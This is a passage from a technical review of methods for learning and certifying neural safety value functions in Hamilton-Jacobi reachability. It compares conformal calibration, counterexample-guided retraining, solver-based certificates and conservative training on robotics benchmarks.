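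Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, found a way to choose states adaptively and still obtain a guarantee. In their example, a drone has to overtake another drone on the way to a gate. The problem has 12 state variables, and they vary two to four at a time. They correct the learned value function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that they can refit after every simulation without retraining the network. The corrected function h predicts whether a fixed, previously learned controller will succeed.

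1. They draw a pool of 4,000 random states (8,000 when four variables vary) without simulating them. They also simulate about 100 other random states, which form a calibration set.
2. Each state in the pool gets a score a(x) = 1 − |h(x)| / max|h|. The score is 1 on the predicted boundary and 0 where |h| is largest.
3. They simulate the state with the highest score, add the result to the data and refit h.
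4. They repeat this until an adjusted score is below 0.3 for every state left in the pool.

The adjustment comes from conformal prediction, which turns errors on a calibration set into a statistical bound. Let e be 1 if h has the wrong sign at a state and 0 otherwise. The method computes |e − a| / (0.1a) for every calibration state and takes a high quantile λ of the results, around the 95th percentile when two variables vary. The adjusted score is a + 0.1λa. With high confidence, e exceeds this score for at most a fraction α + ε_α of all states, where α is the chosen error level and ε_α is a tolerance for the limited size of the calibration set.

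The rest of the argument comes from the original Pick-to-Learn algorithm. Suppose the procedure picked 40 of the 4,000 states and then had no reason to pick any of the others. A new random state would then rarely have been picked either. If it would not have been picked, its adjusted score is below 0.3, so h very probably has the right sign there. Together, the two parts give

share of mislabelled states ≤ ε̄ + α + ε_α,

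where ε̄ bounds the chance that a new state would have been picked, and grows with the number of picks. The confidence is about 90%.

With two variables, α was 0.05, ε_α was 0.03 and the total bound was 0.099, so the calibration step accounts for 0.08 of the bound and the adaptive choice for only 0.019. The bound rose to about 0.17 with three variables and 0.21 with four, mostly because Deglurkar and colleagues allowed a larger α to limit the number of simulations. Lin and Bansal's two methods gave much tighter bounds on the same two-variable problem, 0.05 for the iterative one and as little as 0.003 for the other, but used more samples. Their bounds cover only falsely safe states, whereas Deglurkar and colleagues' bound also covers falsely unsafe ones.

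Deglurkar and colleagues also replaced the boundary score with random numbers. The number of simulations and the guaranteed bound stayed about the same (the bound was 0.099 for both rules on the first two-variable slice), but the boundary rule tended to produce fewer falsely safe and falsely unsafe states.

The stopping rule helps explain why both selection rules needed about the same number of simulations. To make sure it ends, the procedure also multiplies the scores by 0.95 after every pick. If h is right at most of the calibration states, λ is 10 and the adjustment doubles the score. The highest adjusted score after n picks is then about 2 × 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 0.3 at n = 37, whichever rule chose the states.

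Two details weaken the results somewhat. Deglurkar and colleagues compared the methods only on successful runs, and counted a run as failed if it needed more than 70 picks. They also reused one calibration set to decide after every pick whether to stop. The confidence level should strictly account for these repeated checks, but they argue that h depends only weakly on the calibration set.

The calibration set gives some protection against a misplaced boundary because its states come from everywhere, not only from near the predicted boundary. If h is wrong at enough of them, λ rises and the procedure continues. But with 112 calibration states and α = 0.05, the procedure can stop while four of them are still mislabelled, so it could easily miss an error that covers 3% of the slice.

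## Retraining on the errors that a search finds

Once a search has found a counterexample, the obvious repair is to add it to the training data and train the network further. Retraining may create new errors elsewhere, so the two steps alternate until the search finds no more counterexamples. When the search uses an exhaustive solver, researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The method comes from program synthesis, where one procedure proposes a program that works on all the inputs tried so far and another looks for an input on which it fails. As Yang and colleagues describe, researchers have since applied it to neural control barrier functions and to neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles at a target state.

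A version for the cart has a single adjustable number c:

V̂ = p − cv² for v < 0.

The correct c is 0.5, and for c below 0.5, H = −|v|(1 − 2c). Suppose the solver must show that H is at least −0.1 at every velocity between −2 and 0. Training starts at c = 0.3 and changes c as little as possible after each counterexample.

1. The solver returns v = −1, where H is −0.4. Training raises c to 0.45, which brings H at that velocity up to −0.1.
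2. The solver returns v = −2, where H is now −0.2. Training raises c to 0.475.
3. The solver proves that H is at least −0.1 at every velocity in the range, and the loop stops.

Two counterexamples were enough to correct every state because a single number determines the function. A network has hundreds or thousands of parameters, so correcting it at one state may leave neighbouring states wrong. The loop also stops as soon as the stated condition holds, so at v = −1 the final function still labels positions between 0.475 and 0.5 as safe, although the cart cannot stop in time from there.

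The table compares CARe, the three-stage training of Yang and colleagues, and MPC-guided DeepReach, which retrains on corrected values without searching for counterexamples.

| | CARe | Three-stage training | MPC-guided DeepReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | A residual or terminal error above a tolerance | A violation of either one-step condition | Better value estimates at uniformly drawn states |
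| What it adds to the data | Points near the counterexample | The counterexample itself | New value labels |
| Loss | Average error plus a share of the largest error | Lowers V̂ at the counterexample or raises it at the next state | Residual plus the difference from the labels |
| When it stops | The solver finds no counterexample, or training stalls | The solver proves both conditions | After a fixed number of iterations |

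### Lowering a certified error bound

Solanki and colleagues use CARe to reduce the two quantities in their error bound, the terminal error e1 and the residual e2. Their solver, dReal, accepts sine functions, so it can check the kind of network that DeepReach uses. Four searches run in parallel, one each for terminal errors above e1, terminal errors below −e1, residuals above e2 and residuals below −e2. When one finds a counterexample, the others stop. Because dReal works to a finite precision, a point it returns may in fact narrowly satisfy the condition, but its proofs that no counterexample exists are exact.

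Before the first solver call, the network is trained in DeepReach's usual stages with a modified loss. Because the error bound depends on the largest residual, the loss adds a fraction of the largest error in each batch to the batch's average error. That fraction is 10% while the time interval grows and 30% during fine-tuning. The interval grows only when the largest sampled residual is below e2. Fine-tuning ends once the largest sampled residual has been below 95% of e2 for more than 1,000 iterations.

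If the solver then returns a counterexample, fine-tuning resumes with 10% of its samples drawn near that point. This could avoid a weakness of residual-based sampling, which chooses only from points that uniform sampling has already drawn and so can miss a small bad region. An exhaustive solver can find a bad region of any size.

They tested the loop on the double integrator, using a network with a single hidden layer of 16 sine units. The task was to find the states that the cart can reach within one second from a disc of starting states. Since the horizon is one second, the total error bound is e1 + e2, and e2 made up 95% of it. After each success, they lowered the bound by 10% and called the solver again.

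| Round | Error bound | Training time | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Certified |
| 2 | 0.27 | – | 22 s | Counterexample found |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | – | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | – | 237 s | Counterexample found |

After the fifth round, fine-tuning could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 is the final result. The loop completed only one full cycle of counterexample, retraining and proof, between rounds 2 and 3. Round 4 needed no retraining because the network from round 3 already met the tighter bound.

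The solver ran for 2.75 hours in total, almost ten times as long as the recorded training. Each 10% cut in the certified bound doubled the proof time. If this continued, halving the bound again would take about six days, but three proofs on two networks are little evidence for a trend.

Whether 0.243 is a useful bound depends on the size of the starting disc. The margin function is p² + v² − R², where R is the disc's radius. States whose true value is at most c are those the cart can reach from a disc with squared radius R² + c. If the network were exact, a bound of 0.243 would therefore place the reachable set between the sets reachable from discs with squared radii R² − 0.243 and R² + 0.243.

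The paper's text gives a radius of 0.71 (R² = 0.5), but the figure caption gives 0.25. With the larger radius, the inner disc has a radius of 0.51 and about half the original area, and the outer disc has a radius of 0.86 and about one and a half times the original area, which is coarse but usable. With the smaller radius, the outer disc has almost five times the original area and there is no inner disc, so the bound could not confirm that any state is reachable. The smaller radius seems to fit the figure better, because the figure shows positions and velocities between −1 and 1, and from the larger disc the cart could reach position 1 within a second without accelerating.

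A larger network might have had a lower residual, but the solver would have taken longer to check it. On some problems, a larger network would not help. For example, suppose a raft is between two banks at x = −1 and x = 1, and a current can push it either way at speed 1. The margin is l = 1 − |x|, and with τ seconds left the value is 1 − |x| − τ, which has a kink at its peak, x = 0.

A network with sine units is smooth, so its gradient at the peak is zero. The Hamiltonian is then also zero, and the residual is just ∂V̂/∂t, the rate at which the peak rises. If V̂ is accurate, that rate averages about 1. Retraining therefore cannot bring the largest residual much below 1 without making V̂ wrong. With e2 = 1 and 0.4 seconds left, the bound certifies only positions within 0.2 of the middle, although every position within 0.6 is safe.

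The residual at the raft's peak is positive, and only negative residuals can cause falsely safe states. The network would therefore pass a search for negative residuals alone. But other kinks produce negative residuals in a smooth network, for example where a vehicle drifts towards an obstacle that it could pass equally well on either side.

### Certifying a value learned by reinforcement learning

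CARe's bound applies to the DeepReach value function. In February 2026, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, published a similar certificate for a different function, which suits reinforcement learning better. A running cost c(x) is negative inside a target set and zero outside it. The value W(x) is the lowest total cost that any control can achieve, with later costs discounted at a rate λ. It is negative where the system can reach the target and zero everywhere else. Over an infinite horizon, it satisfies

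λW = c(x) + min over u of ⟨∇W, f(x, u)⟩.

The term λW ensures that a constant error produces a nonzero residual. The function V + 0.02 had zero residual in the equation that CARe uses, but adding 0.02 to W changes the left side here by 0.02λ and leaves the right side unchanged. If the residual is at most e everywhere, the error in the value is at most e/λ, however long the horizon is.

The same paper also bounds the error for the discrete-time update that reinforcement learning uses. If one update changes the learned value by at most e at any state, the error is at most e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for one step. In the paper's experiment, λ was 1 and a step lasted 0.05 seconds, so γ was about 0.951. Guaranteeing a value error of at most 0.1 would then require the update to change the value by less than 0.005 at every state. This bound also assumes that no control can take the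 system out of the checked region in one step. The square region in the experiment violates this assumption, because a cart at its edge can be moving outward.

The experiment used the continuous-time equation, again for the double integrator. The network had two hidden layers of 40 sine units, and positions and velocities ranged from −2.5 to 2.5. The solver proved that the residual was at most 0.1 throughout this region, so the value error is also at most 0.1. A separate numerical solution differed from the network by about 0.01. The paper describes the same loop of solver calls and extra training near counterexamples, but this result demonstrates the certificate more than the retraining.

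The certificate can prove that the target is reachable from a state, but not that it is unreachable. The learned value is within 0.1 of the true value, so if it is below −0.1, the true value is negative and the system can reach the target. This margin is a fifth of the full range, since the lowest possible value in the experiment is −0.5. Ruling out reaching the target would require a learned value above 0.1, which is impossible because the true value is at most zero. The paper's outer estimate of the reachable set therefore contains the whole region. If the target is a failure set and the input is a disturbance, the certificate can identify unsafe states but cannot certify any state as safe.

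Retraining to a smaller error would not solve this problem. The true value is exactly zero at every state from which the target cannot be reached, so any positive error bound allows the learned value to be slightly negative there. By contrast, DeepReach's value function is positive at safe states, so a small enough error can ensure that the learned value has the correct sign.

### Clearing violations before calling the solver

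Because each solver call returns only one counterexample, Yang and colleagues train in three stages: pre-training, adversarial training with a search that takes little compute, and training guided by the solver.

Pre-training takes 100,000 iterations and fits the network to the discounted recursion for a fixed policy, with a discount factor of 0.9. The discount creates falsely safe states even if the fit is perfect. Take the cart's path from (0.49, −1) through (0.115, −0.5) to (−0.01, 0), where it stays. The undiscounted value is −0.01 throughout. With the discount, the value is still −0.01 at the last state, but the other two are

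0.1 × 0.115 + 0.9 × (−0.01) = 0.0025 at (0.115, −0.5),

0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.0025 = 0.051 at (0.49, −1).

Both of these states are now falsely safe. Later training thus has to correct a systematic error as well as the network's own mistakes.

Pre-training also adds a little noise to each training state and penalises hidden units that switch on or off as a result. This makes the network easier to verify, because it leaves fewer linear pieces for the solver to check. On the unicycle task, the penalty reduced the time for the final proof from 2,598 seconds to 12. On the quadrotor, the run without any such measure exceeded two hours, while the final proof with the penalty took 2.9 seconds.

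In the adversarial stage, boundary-guided backtracking runs at every iteration and stores the counterexamples it finds. The network then trains on random samples from this store. With positive values meaning safe, the two main losses are

- for constraint counterexamples: the average of V̂(x),
- for invariance counterexamples: the average of V̂(x) − V̂(f(x)).

Minimising the first loss lowers the learned value at states in the failure set. Minimising the second can lower the value of the present state, raise the value of the next one, or both. Neither loss gives the network a correct value to match, because that value can't be worked out from a violation of a one-step condition. As printed, the losses also have no cut-off, so minimising them keeps moving the values in the same direction after the violation has gone. A third term in the loss counteracts the tendency of the predicted safe set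 to shrink.

When the search has found nothing for a set number of iterations, the solver checks both conditions. Any counterexample it returns goes into the store, and adversarial training resumes. The procedure ends when the solver proves that neither condition has a counterexample.

All nine tasks ended with a proof. The table shows how many solver calls each one needed, how long the last call took, and what share of the truly safe states the final network labelled safe. To estimate that share, Yang and colleagues simulated 100 steps from random states and counted a state as safe if the trajectory never failed. The last column lists the parts of the problem they replaced with a fitted neural network.

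| Task | Solver calls | Final proof | Safe states labelled safe | Fitted parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1 | 0.5 s | 94% | None |
| Pendulum | 1 | 3.9 s | 96% | Dynamics |
| Unicycle | 1 | 11.6 s | 91% | Dynamics and margin function |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1.4 s | 75% | None |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 2.9 s | 91% | Dynamics |
| Cart with pole | 1 | 171.5 s | 40% | Dynamics |
| Point mass | 4 | 48.2 s | 59% | Dynamics and margin function |
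| Robot arm | 15 | 5.5 s | 40% | Margin function |
| Robot dog | 2 | 311.9 s | 87% | Dynamics and margin function |

Of the 30 solver calls, 21 returned a counterexample that the gradient search had missed, 14 of them on the robot arm. On that task, the gradient search found almost no new counterexamples after about 10,000 iterations, and the solver found most of the counterexamples in the remaining 15,000 iterations. If training had stopped when the gradient search found no counterexamples, four of the nine networks would still have contained errors.

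The cart with a pole passed on the first call, but its network labels 60% of the safe states as unsafe.

Only the double integrator and lane keeping use the original equations throughout. The robot arm's dynamics are exact, but a network approximates the margin function that defines its failure set, so a state could pass the check and still be in the true failure set.

Errors in fitted dynamics can also invalidate a proof of forward invariance. Suppose the cart's learned value is 0.005 at some state and the fitted model predicts the same value after the next step. If the model places the cart 0.01 too far from the wall, the real next state has a value of −0.005 and lies outside the predicted safe set. One remedy would be to require the next value to exceed zero by a margin that covers the model's largest error. But Yang and colleagues fit the dynamics by minimising an average squared error,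 which does not bound the largest error.

They argue that the mismatch does not affect their benchmark because one can treat the fitted model as the system under study. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a safety claim about a real robot would still need a bound on the model error. They leave exact verification of nonlinear dynamics to future work.

For the robot dog, they also compared their verified network with an unverified one that another group had trained and used on a real robot. On a trajectory that ended in a collision, the unverified network labelled the starting state safe and switched to unsafe only partway along. The verified network labelled every state on the trajectory unsafe. They chose this trajectory because it failed, so it illustrates the kind of error that retraining can remove but doesn't show how common such errors were.

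Success on nine tasks does not mean that the loop always works. Yang and colleagues list four ways in which it can fail:

- The search keeps finding counterexamples that training cannot remove, perhaps because correcting new ones brings back old ones.
- The search finds nothing, but the solver keeps returning counterexamples.
- A solver call takes too long.
- The network ends up labelling every state unsafe.

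### Retraining on corrected values

MPC-guided DeepReach gives the network estimated values to match, unlike the one-step losses. Feng and colleagues start from random states and times and run the same kind of search as MADR, but over control sequences instead of disturbances. After ten rounds of 100 sequences each, the smallest margin on the best trajectory becomes the label for the starting state. Each later state on that trajectory is labeled with the smallest margin from that point on. On the vertical drone, 300 starting states produced about 10,000 labels in roughly a second.

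The network first trains on the labels alone. It then trains on both labels and residuals while the time interval grows backward from the end of the horizon. A weight on the label loss keeps the gradients of the two losses about the same size.

Training with both losses worked better than training with either alone. On the drone, Feng and colleagues could not verify any safe volume at a 99.9% safety level with the residual alone or with 10 million labels alone. With both losses and only 10,000 labels, they verified 24.6% of the state space as safe, close to the true safe share of 26.2%. On the quadrotor, the verified share was 71% with the residual alone, 43% with labels alone and 94% with both.

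Random control sequences become less effective over long horizons, so the labels get worse. Feng and colleagues therefore rebuild the labels with the current network each time the training interval grows by 0.2 seconds. Each new simulation covers only the next 0.2 seconds, and the label is the smaller of the lowest margin during the simulation and V̂ at its last state.

These labels can repeat the network's errors. In the cart example with V̂ = V + 0.02, 0.2 seconds of full braking from (0.49, −1) lead to (0.31, −0.8), where the true value is −0.01 but the learned value is 0.01. The starting state therefore gets the label 0.01, which marks it as safe even though the cart will hit the wall. Simulating the full second would have given the correct label, −0.01. Labels from the shorter simulation are reliable only if the network is already accurate at later times. The exact terminal condition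 ensures this at the end of the horizon, but errors can accumulate over the five windows of a one-second problem.

In the drone test, the new labels improved the results overall. Without rebuilding, the mean squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.229, and the verified share of the state space fell from 24.6% to 20.0%.

The final 10,000 iterations are a fine-tuning stage with a lower learning rate and a different label loss. Normally, the loss at a state is |label − V̂|. If V̂ is positive or zero and the label is negative, the loss becomes

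100 × |label − V̂| × V̂.

The slope of this loss determines how strongly training lowers V̂. The ordinary loss has a slope of 1, and the new one has a slope of 100 × (2V̂ + |label|). The new slope is 3 when V̂ is 0.01 and the label is −0.01, and rises to 75 when they are 0.25 and −0.25. The stage therefore concentrates on the worst falsely safe states. Very close to the boundary, where 2V̂ + |label| is below 0.01, the slope is smaller than that of the ordinary loss.

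The heavier weight also makes wrong labels more harmful. If the random search misses the only control sequence that would save a state, that safe state gets a negative label, and fine-tuning pushes the network towards classifying it as unsafe.

Feng and colleagues measured each stage's contribution by leaving that stage out. The table shows the share of the state space they could verify as safe at the 99.9% level.

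| Training | Drone | Quadrotor | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 24.6% | 93.7% | 76.1% |
| Without fine-tuning | 24.4% | 93.2% | 66.5% |
| Without initial training on labels | 24.0% | 93.9% | 65.6% |
| Without the growing time interval | 23.5% | 0% | 0% |

The growing time interval matters by far the most. Fine-tuning made little difference on the drone and the quadrotor, but it raised the verified share on the race car by almost ten percentage points. This could be because fine-tuning lowered a few high false values, since the highest of these set the verification threshold. The figures don't include the spread between runs, so differences of half a point mean little.

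Leaving out the stage removes both the heavier weight and 10,000 iterations at a lower learning rate, so the test does not show that the heavier weight caused the improvement. Running those iterations with the ordinary loss would separate the two effects. Fine-tuning worsened both DeepReach and the network trained only on labels. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

MPC-guided DeepReach samples its starting states uniformly, so it can miss a small faulty region no matter how heavily the loss would penalize the error there. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing more informative states in future work. One could start by relabelling the counterexamples that a gradient search or a solver returns.

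## Whether retraining removes errors or moves them

After a round of retraining, the next search often finds new counterexamples, but this does not necessarily mean that the repair failed. They may be existing errors that the repair exposed. They may also be old errors that the latest update brought back, which machine learning researchers call forgetting. When a search finds nothing, it may be because the network now labels so few states safe that there is little left to check.

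### When new counterexamples are progress

A network might label states A, B and C safe when A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to failure. At first only C fails the one-step test, because A and B lead to states labelled safe. Once retraining relabels C as unsafe, B fails the test, and relabelling B then makes A fail. The search finds one counterexample in each of three rounds, while the number of falsely safe states falls from three to zero.

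The number of counterexamples can even rise from one round to the next. If ten states, rather than one, lead to B, the search finds one, one and ten counterexamples in the three rounds, but the number of falsely safe states falls from 12 to 11 to 10 to 0.

With V̂ = V + 0.02, the cart's path from (0.49, −1) through (0.115, −0.5) to (−0.01, 0) is such a chain. A search finds the last state first, and correcting each state lets the search find the one before it.

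This process relabels as unsafe any state that is in the failure set or leads to a state labeled unsafe. It always ends on a finite graph where every state has one successor.

1. Each round relabels at least one state, so the rounds must stop.
2. When they stop, no state labelled safe leads to one labelled unsafe, so the predicted safe set is forward invariant.
3. If an invariant set without failure states had safe labels at the start, it keeps them, because each member's successor belongs to the same set.

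The remaining states form the largest invariant subset of those labeled safe at the start. Yang and colleagues describe the same iteration in model predictive control, where it starts from the whole state space.

However, relabelling spreads false unsafe labels backward just as it spreads correct ones. If the network wrongly labels (0.225, −0.5) as unsafe, the process also relabels as unsafe (0.6, −1), from which the cart could have stopped, and every state that leads there.

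Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, carry out this kind of repair on a grid. They start from an approximate value function, such as a learned one, and update it with one of two rules:

V̂ₖ₊₁ = min{ l, V̂ₖ + Δ·H } or V̂ₖ₊₁ = V̂ₖ + Δ·min{0, H},

where Δ is a time step and H is the Hamiltonian for V̂ₖ. The first rule can raise or lower a value, and the second can only lower it.

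If the first rule converges, it converges to a safe function, but it can label unsafe states as safe before then. Suppose the only error on the cart is a small falsely safe patch around (0.115, −0.5). After half a second's worth of updates, that state has the right label because the cart hits the wall from there. But (0.49, −1), which had the right label before, is now falsely safe because braking takes the cart into the original patch. Another half second's worth of updates moves the error to (1.115, −1.5). The error keeps moving back along the braking trajectory until it leaves the range of velocities on the grid.

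To prevent this, Tonkens and colleagues apply the second rule until the values stop changing. This phase cannot label any new unsafe states as safe, and the set of states still labeled safe at the end is invariant. They then switch to the first rule, which adds only states from which the system can safely reach that set. They prove that the set of falsely safe states never grows in either phase if the first phase converges and the environment stays the same.

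The second phase can't help if the first phase removes every state. The empty set that remains counts as invariant because it contains no state that could leave it. The second phase then has nothing to expand from, so the result stays empty.

*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses only the lowering rule and applies it locally. This reduces the computation by about two orders of magnitude, enough to handle systems with one or two more state variables. The method converges to the largest invariant subset of the initial safe set, so it cannot recover safe states outside that set. In tests on a fine grid, there were no unsafe trajectories. On coarser grids a few remained, about as many as with a full grid solution.

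### How a correction can revive an old error

A grid stores a separate value for each point, but a network's weights affect its output at many states. Suppose a simple network for the cart learns the stopping distance as a + b|v|, so V̂ = p − a − b|v| when the cart is approaching the wall. Earlier rounds corrected an error at v = −2 and set a = 0 and b = 1. The predicted distance at v = −2 is then 2, which is correct, and no state with a velocity between −2 and 0 is falsely safe.

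At v = −0.5 the network predicts a distance of 0.5, although the cart needs only 0.125. A gradient step to correct this shortens the predicted distance there by 0.1, changing a to −0.08 and b to 0.96. At v = −2 the same step shortens the predicted distance by 0.16, to 1.84, so the network again wrongly classifies every position between 1.84 and 2 as safe.

The one-step losses add another way for errors to return. Suppose retraining has correctly lowered the value of C in the chain. B is now an invariance counterexample, and its loss is V̂(B) − V̂(C). Training can reduce this loss by lowering V̂(B) or by raising V̂(C). If it raises V̂(C) above zero, the conflict disappears, but C is falsely safe again. The next search finds C, and the loop can alternate between these two errors. The process on the graph avoids this because it only changes labels from safe to unsafe.

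Research on other networks gives reasons to expect both effects. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) warns that training on a growing set of counterexamples can overfit to those states and cause large violations elsewhere. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to remove known errors or avoid creating new ones. Some methods that edit the weights directly have the same weakness, since repairing the output for one input can undo an earlier repair.

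The usual precaution is to keep old counterexamples and continue training on them, as Yang and colleagues do. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which trains neural Lyapunov functions, also accumulates them. Its exact verifier returns several at once from across the domain, including fifteen from one call in a pendulum run. Training then moves each counterexample to the worst violation nearby. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) adds points around each counterexample, in the hope that the network learns smooth behaviour there instead of fitting a single point.

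A store protects only the states in it and perhaps their neighbours. It can also make the predicted safe set too small if training keeps lowering values that are already low enough.

### How the predicted safe set shrinks

The one-step conditions apply only to states that the network labels safe. A smaller predicted safe set therefore often has fewer states where the conditions can fail, and an empty set has none.

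The losses of Yang and colleagues do little to prevent this. For an invariance counterexample, training minimises the difference V̂(x) − V̂(f(x)), so both values can fall together. Suppose the present state has a value of 0.01 and the next state −0.01, giving a loss of 0.02. If training changes the values to −0.5 and −0.3, the loss falls to −0.2 and the counterexample is gone, but both states are now labelled unsafe. If both were in fact safe, the network has two wrong labels instead of one. Yang and colleagues suggest that such joint drops may be one reason for the severe shrinkage they saw.

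The one-parameter function from the previous section, V̂ = p − cv² for v < 0, shows how far this can go. Half a second of full braking from (p, −1) leads to (p − 0.375, −0.5), so the loss is

(p − c) − (p − 0.375 − 0.25c) = 0.375 − 0.75c.

At this velocity, counterexamples exist only while c is below 0.5, the correct value. But the loss keeps falling as c increases, so c keeps rising if training continues to sample the stored counterexample after correcting it. For positions up to 4 and velocities between −2 and 0, the function mislabels 20% of the safe states at c = 1 and 64% at c = 5.

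One remedy is to raise V̂ at random states during retraining. This enlarges the predicted safe set, but it also pushes unsafe states into it. Yang and colleagues instead raise V̂ only at what they call entering states. These lie outside the failure set and have an unsafe label, but their next state has a safe one. In each iteration, they draw 1,000 random states and select those with

l(x) ≥ δ, V̂(x) < 0 and V̂(f(x)) ≥ δ,

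where δ = 0.01. An extra term in the loss then raises V̂ at these states. If the predicted safe set is already invariant and free of failure states, adding an entering state keeps it so, because the system moves from that state into the set and stays there. The margin δ makes it less likely that the network also raises unsafe neighbours above zero.

The next table compares the two remedies with training that uses neither. It gives the share of truly safe states that the final network labels safe, and the number of retraining iterations, in thousands, before the exhaustive solver accepted that network.

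| Task | Safe states kept, no remedy | Safe states kept, random states | Safe states kept, entering states | Iterations, no remedy | Iterations, random states | Iterations, entering states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 89.7% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pendulum | 85.6% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unicycle | 67.1% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Lane keeping | 65.1% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
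| Quadrotor | 87.2% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Cart with pole | 1.4% | 20.7% | 40.4% | 4.1 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Point mass | 18.0% | 54.9% | 59.4% | 1.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Robot arm | 0.0% | 40.5% | 40.3% | 3.5 | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| Robot dog | 65.9% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 4.0 | 12.2 | 6.3 |

Without a remedy, the robot arm's network passed exhaustive verification with an empty predicted safe set, and it took about a seventh as many iterations as the entering-state version. Training without a remedy was faster than the entering-state version on six of the nine tasks, so passing verification quickly can be a warning sign.

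Most of the gain comes from using any remedy at all, but on the cart-pole system, choosing entering states over random ones doubles the share of safe states kept. On the robot arm, the shares are nearly equal, but the random-state version needed three times as many iterations. Yang and colleagues attribute such delays to the unsafe states that random sampling adds to the set, which training then has to remove.

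Entering states can be unsafe too, because the method selects them using a network that is still unverified. Suppose retraining has correctly lowered V̂ below zero at (0.49, −1), but the next state, (0.115, −0.5), still has a learned value of 0.02. Then (0.49, −1) counts as an entering state, and the extra term pushes it back into the predicted safe set. The error moves to an earlier state, as it does under the first grid rule. Once training corrects (0.115, −0.5), the search finds (0.49, −1) again.

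Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect it to be rare, since the predicted safe set usually soon becomes smaller than the true one. That is plausible late in training but less convincing at the start, when the discount factor used in pre-training has made the predicted set too large.

The method also cannot recover once the set is empty. If no state is labelled safe, no state can be entering, so the extra term has nothing to raise.

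### When the safe states are lost

For the robot arm, Yang and colleagues plotted the share of safe states kept and the total number of counterexamples found as retraining progressed. Early on, the search found many counterexamples in every iteration, and the share fell quickly. Later, when most counterexamples came from the solver, each update used only a few, and the share barely changed until the final proof.

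The loss of safe states thus came mostly from the bulk corrections at the start rather than the long final phase. The set had to shrink somewhat at that point, because a pre-trained set that is too large contains unsafe states that must be removed. But the plotted share counts only truly safe states, so any drop in it means that retraining introduced new errors.

The plot also gives weak evidence against widespread forgetting. If many old errors had returned late in the run, the gradient search would probably have found some of them. But the plot cannot show whether the counterexamples that only the solver found were new or returning, because its running total counts both.

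*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* also compared how many safe states this procedure and its own region-based search keep, running each three times. On the robot arm, the original procedure kept an average of 49% of the safe states (standard deviation 8 percentage points), and the region-based version kept 70% (standard deviation 2 points). On the cart with a pole, both kept about 45%. On a new task, steering a small racing car around obstacles, the region-based version kept 62%, while the original procedure ran out of time.

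The proposed explanation is that when counterexamples are isolated, the loop corrects one point after another but leaves nearby violations in place. This fits the robot arm results, but the experiment did not count the violations left near corrected points. On the cart-pole, the rectangular regions follow the safe set's curved boundaries poorly.

### Training for errors on the safe side

Instead of correcting errors one by one, a solver can aim slightly too low from the start, so that the errors it inevitably makes mostly affect safe states. Givens and colleagues do this in ConDR. The network has the terminal condition and V̂ ≤ l built in. Write q for ∂V̂/∂t + H, which must be at least zero if V̂ is to stay below the true value. ConDR aims for q ≥ ε, with ε = 0.02 in most of the experiments, and its loss averages three terms over the collocation points:

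- max{0, ε − q}, with weight 1, which penalises values of q that are too low,
- min{ |q − ε|, l − V̂ }, with weight 1.2, which is small only if q is close to ε or V̂ is close to l,
- max{0, q − ε}, with weight 0.15, which lightly penalises values of q that are too high.

The second term is meant to prevent shrinkage. When Givens and colleagues trained with the first term alone and ε = 0, the network labelled every state unsafe. It had no falsely safe states, and no sampled point violated q ≥ 0. But when they used it as a safety filter in the three-dimensional aircraft game, 35% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 18% without a filter. Because every state was labelled unsafe, the learned controller steered all the time, and the network's gradients probably gave it little useful guidance.

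Givens and colleagues measured both types of error against a grid solution. The table also includes MADR, the solver that searches for disturbances, with and without ConDR's loss. It lists falsely safe states as a percentage of all unsafe states, and falsely unsafe states as a percentage of all safe states.

| Training | Falsely safe, 3 dimensions | Falsely unsafe, 3 dimensions | Falsely safe, 6 dimensions | Falsely unsafe, 6 dimensions |
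|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 1.23% | 0.32% |
| ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.06% | 0.65% |
| MADR | 2.66% | 0.21% | 1.96% | 0.40% |
| MADR with ConDR's loss | 1.72% | 0.20% | 0.23% | 0.52% |

In six dimensions, ConDR has one twentieth of DeepReach's falsely safe rate and twice its falsely unsafe rate. Because the unsafe set fills only 7.4% of the state space, ConDR gives up about three and a half safe states by volume for each falsely safe state it avoids. This loss is modest, at about 0.3% of the state space.

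One of the five networks accounts for the entire average rate of falsely safe states in three dimensions. The other four had no such states, so its rate must have been about 0.45%, twice DeepReach's average.

Some of the changes reduced both types of error instead of trading one for the other. Adding ConDR's loss to MADR did so in three dimensions, although the falsely unsafe rate hardly changed. The reduction was clearer for DeepReach with only the constraint V̂ ≤ l built in, where the falsely safe rate fell from 0.22% to 0.14% and the falsely unsafe rate from 0.59% to 0.35%.

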